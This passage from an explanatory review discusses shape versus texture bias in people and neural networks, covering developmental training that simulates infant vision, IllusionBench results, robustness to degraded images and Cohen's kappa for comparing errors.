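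The people in this experiment already preferred shape when they arrived. The preference cannot have come from the training images, which gave them a reason to use the other cue. It is not necessarily innate, because adults have had decades to learn that shape is a good guide to what things are.

Some evidence suggests that experience contributes to people's preference for shape. Malhotra and colleagues cite studies in which intensive teaching of new object names gave very young children a shape bias. Lu and colleagues note that children born with cataracts can have lasting difficulty recognizing how the parts of an image fit together, even after surgery, which suggests that early vision matters. The cataract findings, however, concern the ability to use shape rather than a preference for it.

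If people learn to prefer shape from experience, pretraining should be able to give a network the same preference. Malhotra and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on Stylized-ImageNet. It used shape more than the ordinary network did, and when both cues were equally reliable, it could often classify by either one. But when the non-shape cue was more reliable, the network switched to it, even when the researchers froze every layer except the last. They conclude that networks learn whatever is most predictive in the new images, while people continue to look for shape.

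The conclusion about people is well supported, but freezing the layers was a weak way to preserve the network's preference. It fixed the features the network computed but let training change how the last layer weighted them. Much of the preference between cues seems to depend on this weighting, since Mummadi and colleagues could shift a network toward shape just by rescaling its existing filters. A person learning new categories presumably also has to reweight information already available, so the interesting difference is how conservatively people do this.

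A learned preference and limited memory can also work together. Children may learn early that shape is a good guide to names, and limited memory may then make adults less likely to look for other cues. The failures in the experiments without a coherent shape suggest limited memory, because there was no shape to prefer.

### Training on an infant's view

Lu and colleagues tested whether a network develops a stronger shape bias if its training images change as human sight does. Newborns have blurry vision with little contrast or color, and their sight improves over years. The researchers used measurements of this development from birth to age 25 to degrade the training images. The network first received images as a baby might see them, and the images became sharper and gained contrast and color as training went on.

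They simulated blur by averaging nearby pixels with a bell-shaped weighting of width $\sigma$. For an image $w$ pixels wide and a visual acuity of $x$, where normal adult acuity is 1,

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100\,x}$$

A 224-pixel image gets a blur with a width of 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at normal acuity. For color, the researchers mixed the photograph with its grayscale copy in proportion to how well people of the simulated age distinguish colors. For contrast, they broke each image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deleted those whose strength fell below a threshold, which dropped as the simulated child grew older.

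The main networks were ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. After ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34% and classified 63.0% of new photographs correctly. One version of the developmental training raised the shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A second raised the shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. A third reached a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range. The same method also made eight other architectures more shape-biased.

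Lu and colleagues describe this as the strongest reliance on shape yet reported. Their highest score was 94%, from a network trained on a smaller collection of 280,000 photographs. That is only one point above the score Naseer and colleagues measured for a transformer trained on Stylized-ImageNet. But that transformer was much less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the more notable result is the version that gained 36 points of shape bias without losing accuracy.

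Most of the effect came from the contrast changes. A network trained with these alone had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three changes together. The researchers explain that the strongest wave patterns in a photograph carry the overall structure of the objects, while the weak ones are mostly texture. The contrast changes delete the weak patterns, which removes texture from the training images, much as other augmentations do.

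When Lu and colleagues showed the network the same degraded images in random rather than developmental order, it made fewer shape choices and more texture choices, especially later in training. This is the best evidence that the developmental sequence contributes something beyond ordinary augmentation. The network became shape-biased at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to the age at which children do, but this match is less convincing because the researchers chose how many months each pass through the images represents. A different choice would assign a different age to the same point in training.

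The method also simplifies infant vision. Babies watch moving scenes, choose where to look and touch things, while the network received labeled photographs. Lu and colleagues say that their images do not exactly reproduce what infants see.

### Human-like scores and human-like vision

A network can match people's shape bias and still recognize objects differently. Lu and colleagues tested this with IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 scenes whose parts form one of 16 abstract shapes. They say people recognize such shapes easily. The table gives the percentage of images for which a model named the shape.

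| Model | Shapes named (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized images | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2 |
| ResNet-50, developmental training for the highest shape bias | 36.2 |

The network trained on stylized images has one of the highest shape biases on the conflict images, but it named few of these shapes. Its internal activations grouped the pictures by scene. This agrees with Doshi and colleagues' results on visual anagrams. Developmental training helped more, but even that network missed almost two thirds of the shapes.

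Networks with developmental training were also more robust to degraded images. As blur increased, their accuracy fell at about the same rate as it did for 20 people. Blur is a less demanding test than noise, rain or snow, because these networks had trained on blurred images. At the strongest levels of noise, rain and snow, they were about twice as accurate as the ordinary network.

Agreement on individual errors is a stricter standard than average accuracy. Two observers who are each right on 80% of the images will agree on 68% of them by chance, because both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement expected by chance:

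$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the two observers agree on 84% of the images, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means they share no more errors than expected by chance, even if they are equally accurate.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with people. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, CLIP came closest to people across a range of benchmarks. Burgert and colleagues summarize a less encouraging result, that even networks that cope well with distorted images make errors on different images than people do. Their own tests also found CLIP closest to people, but they compared average accuracy after suppressing each cue.

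People do not agree perfectly with each other, which limits how well any network can match them. For their photographs, Burgert and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.54 on image-by-image agreement between people and 0.65 on agreement between networks.
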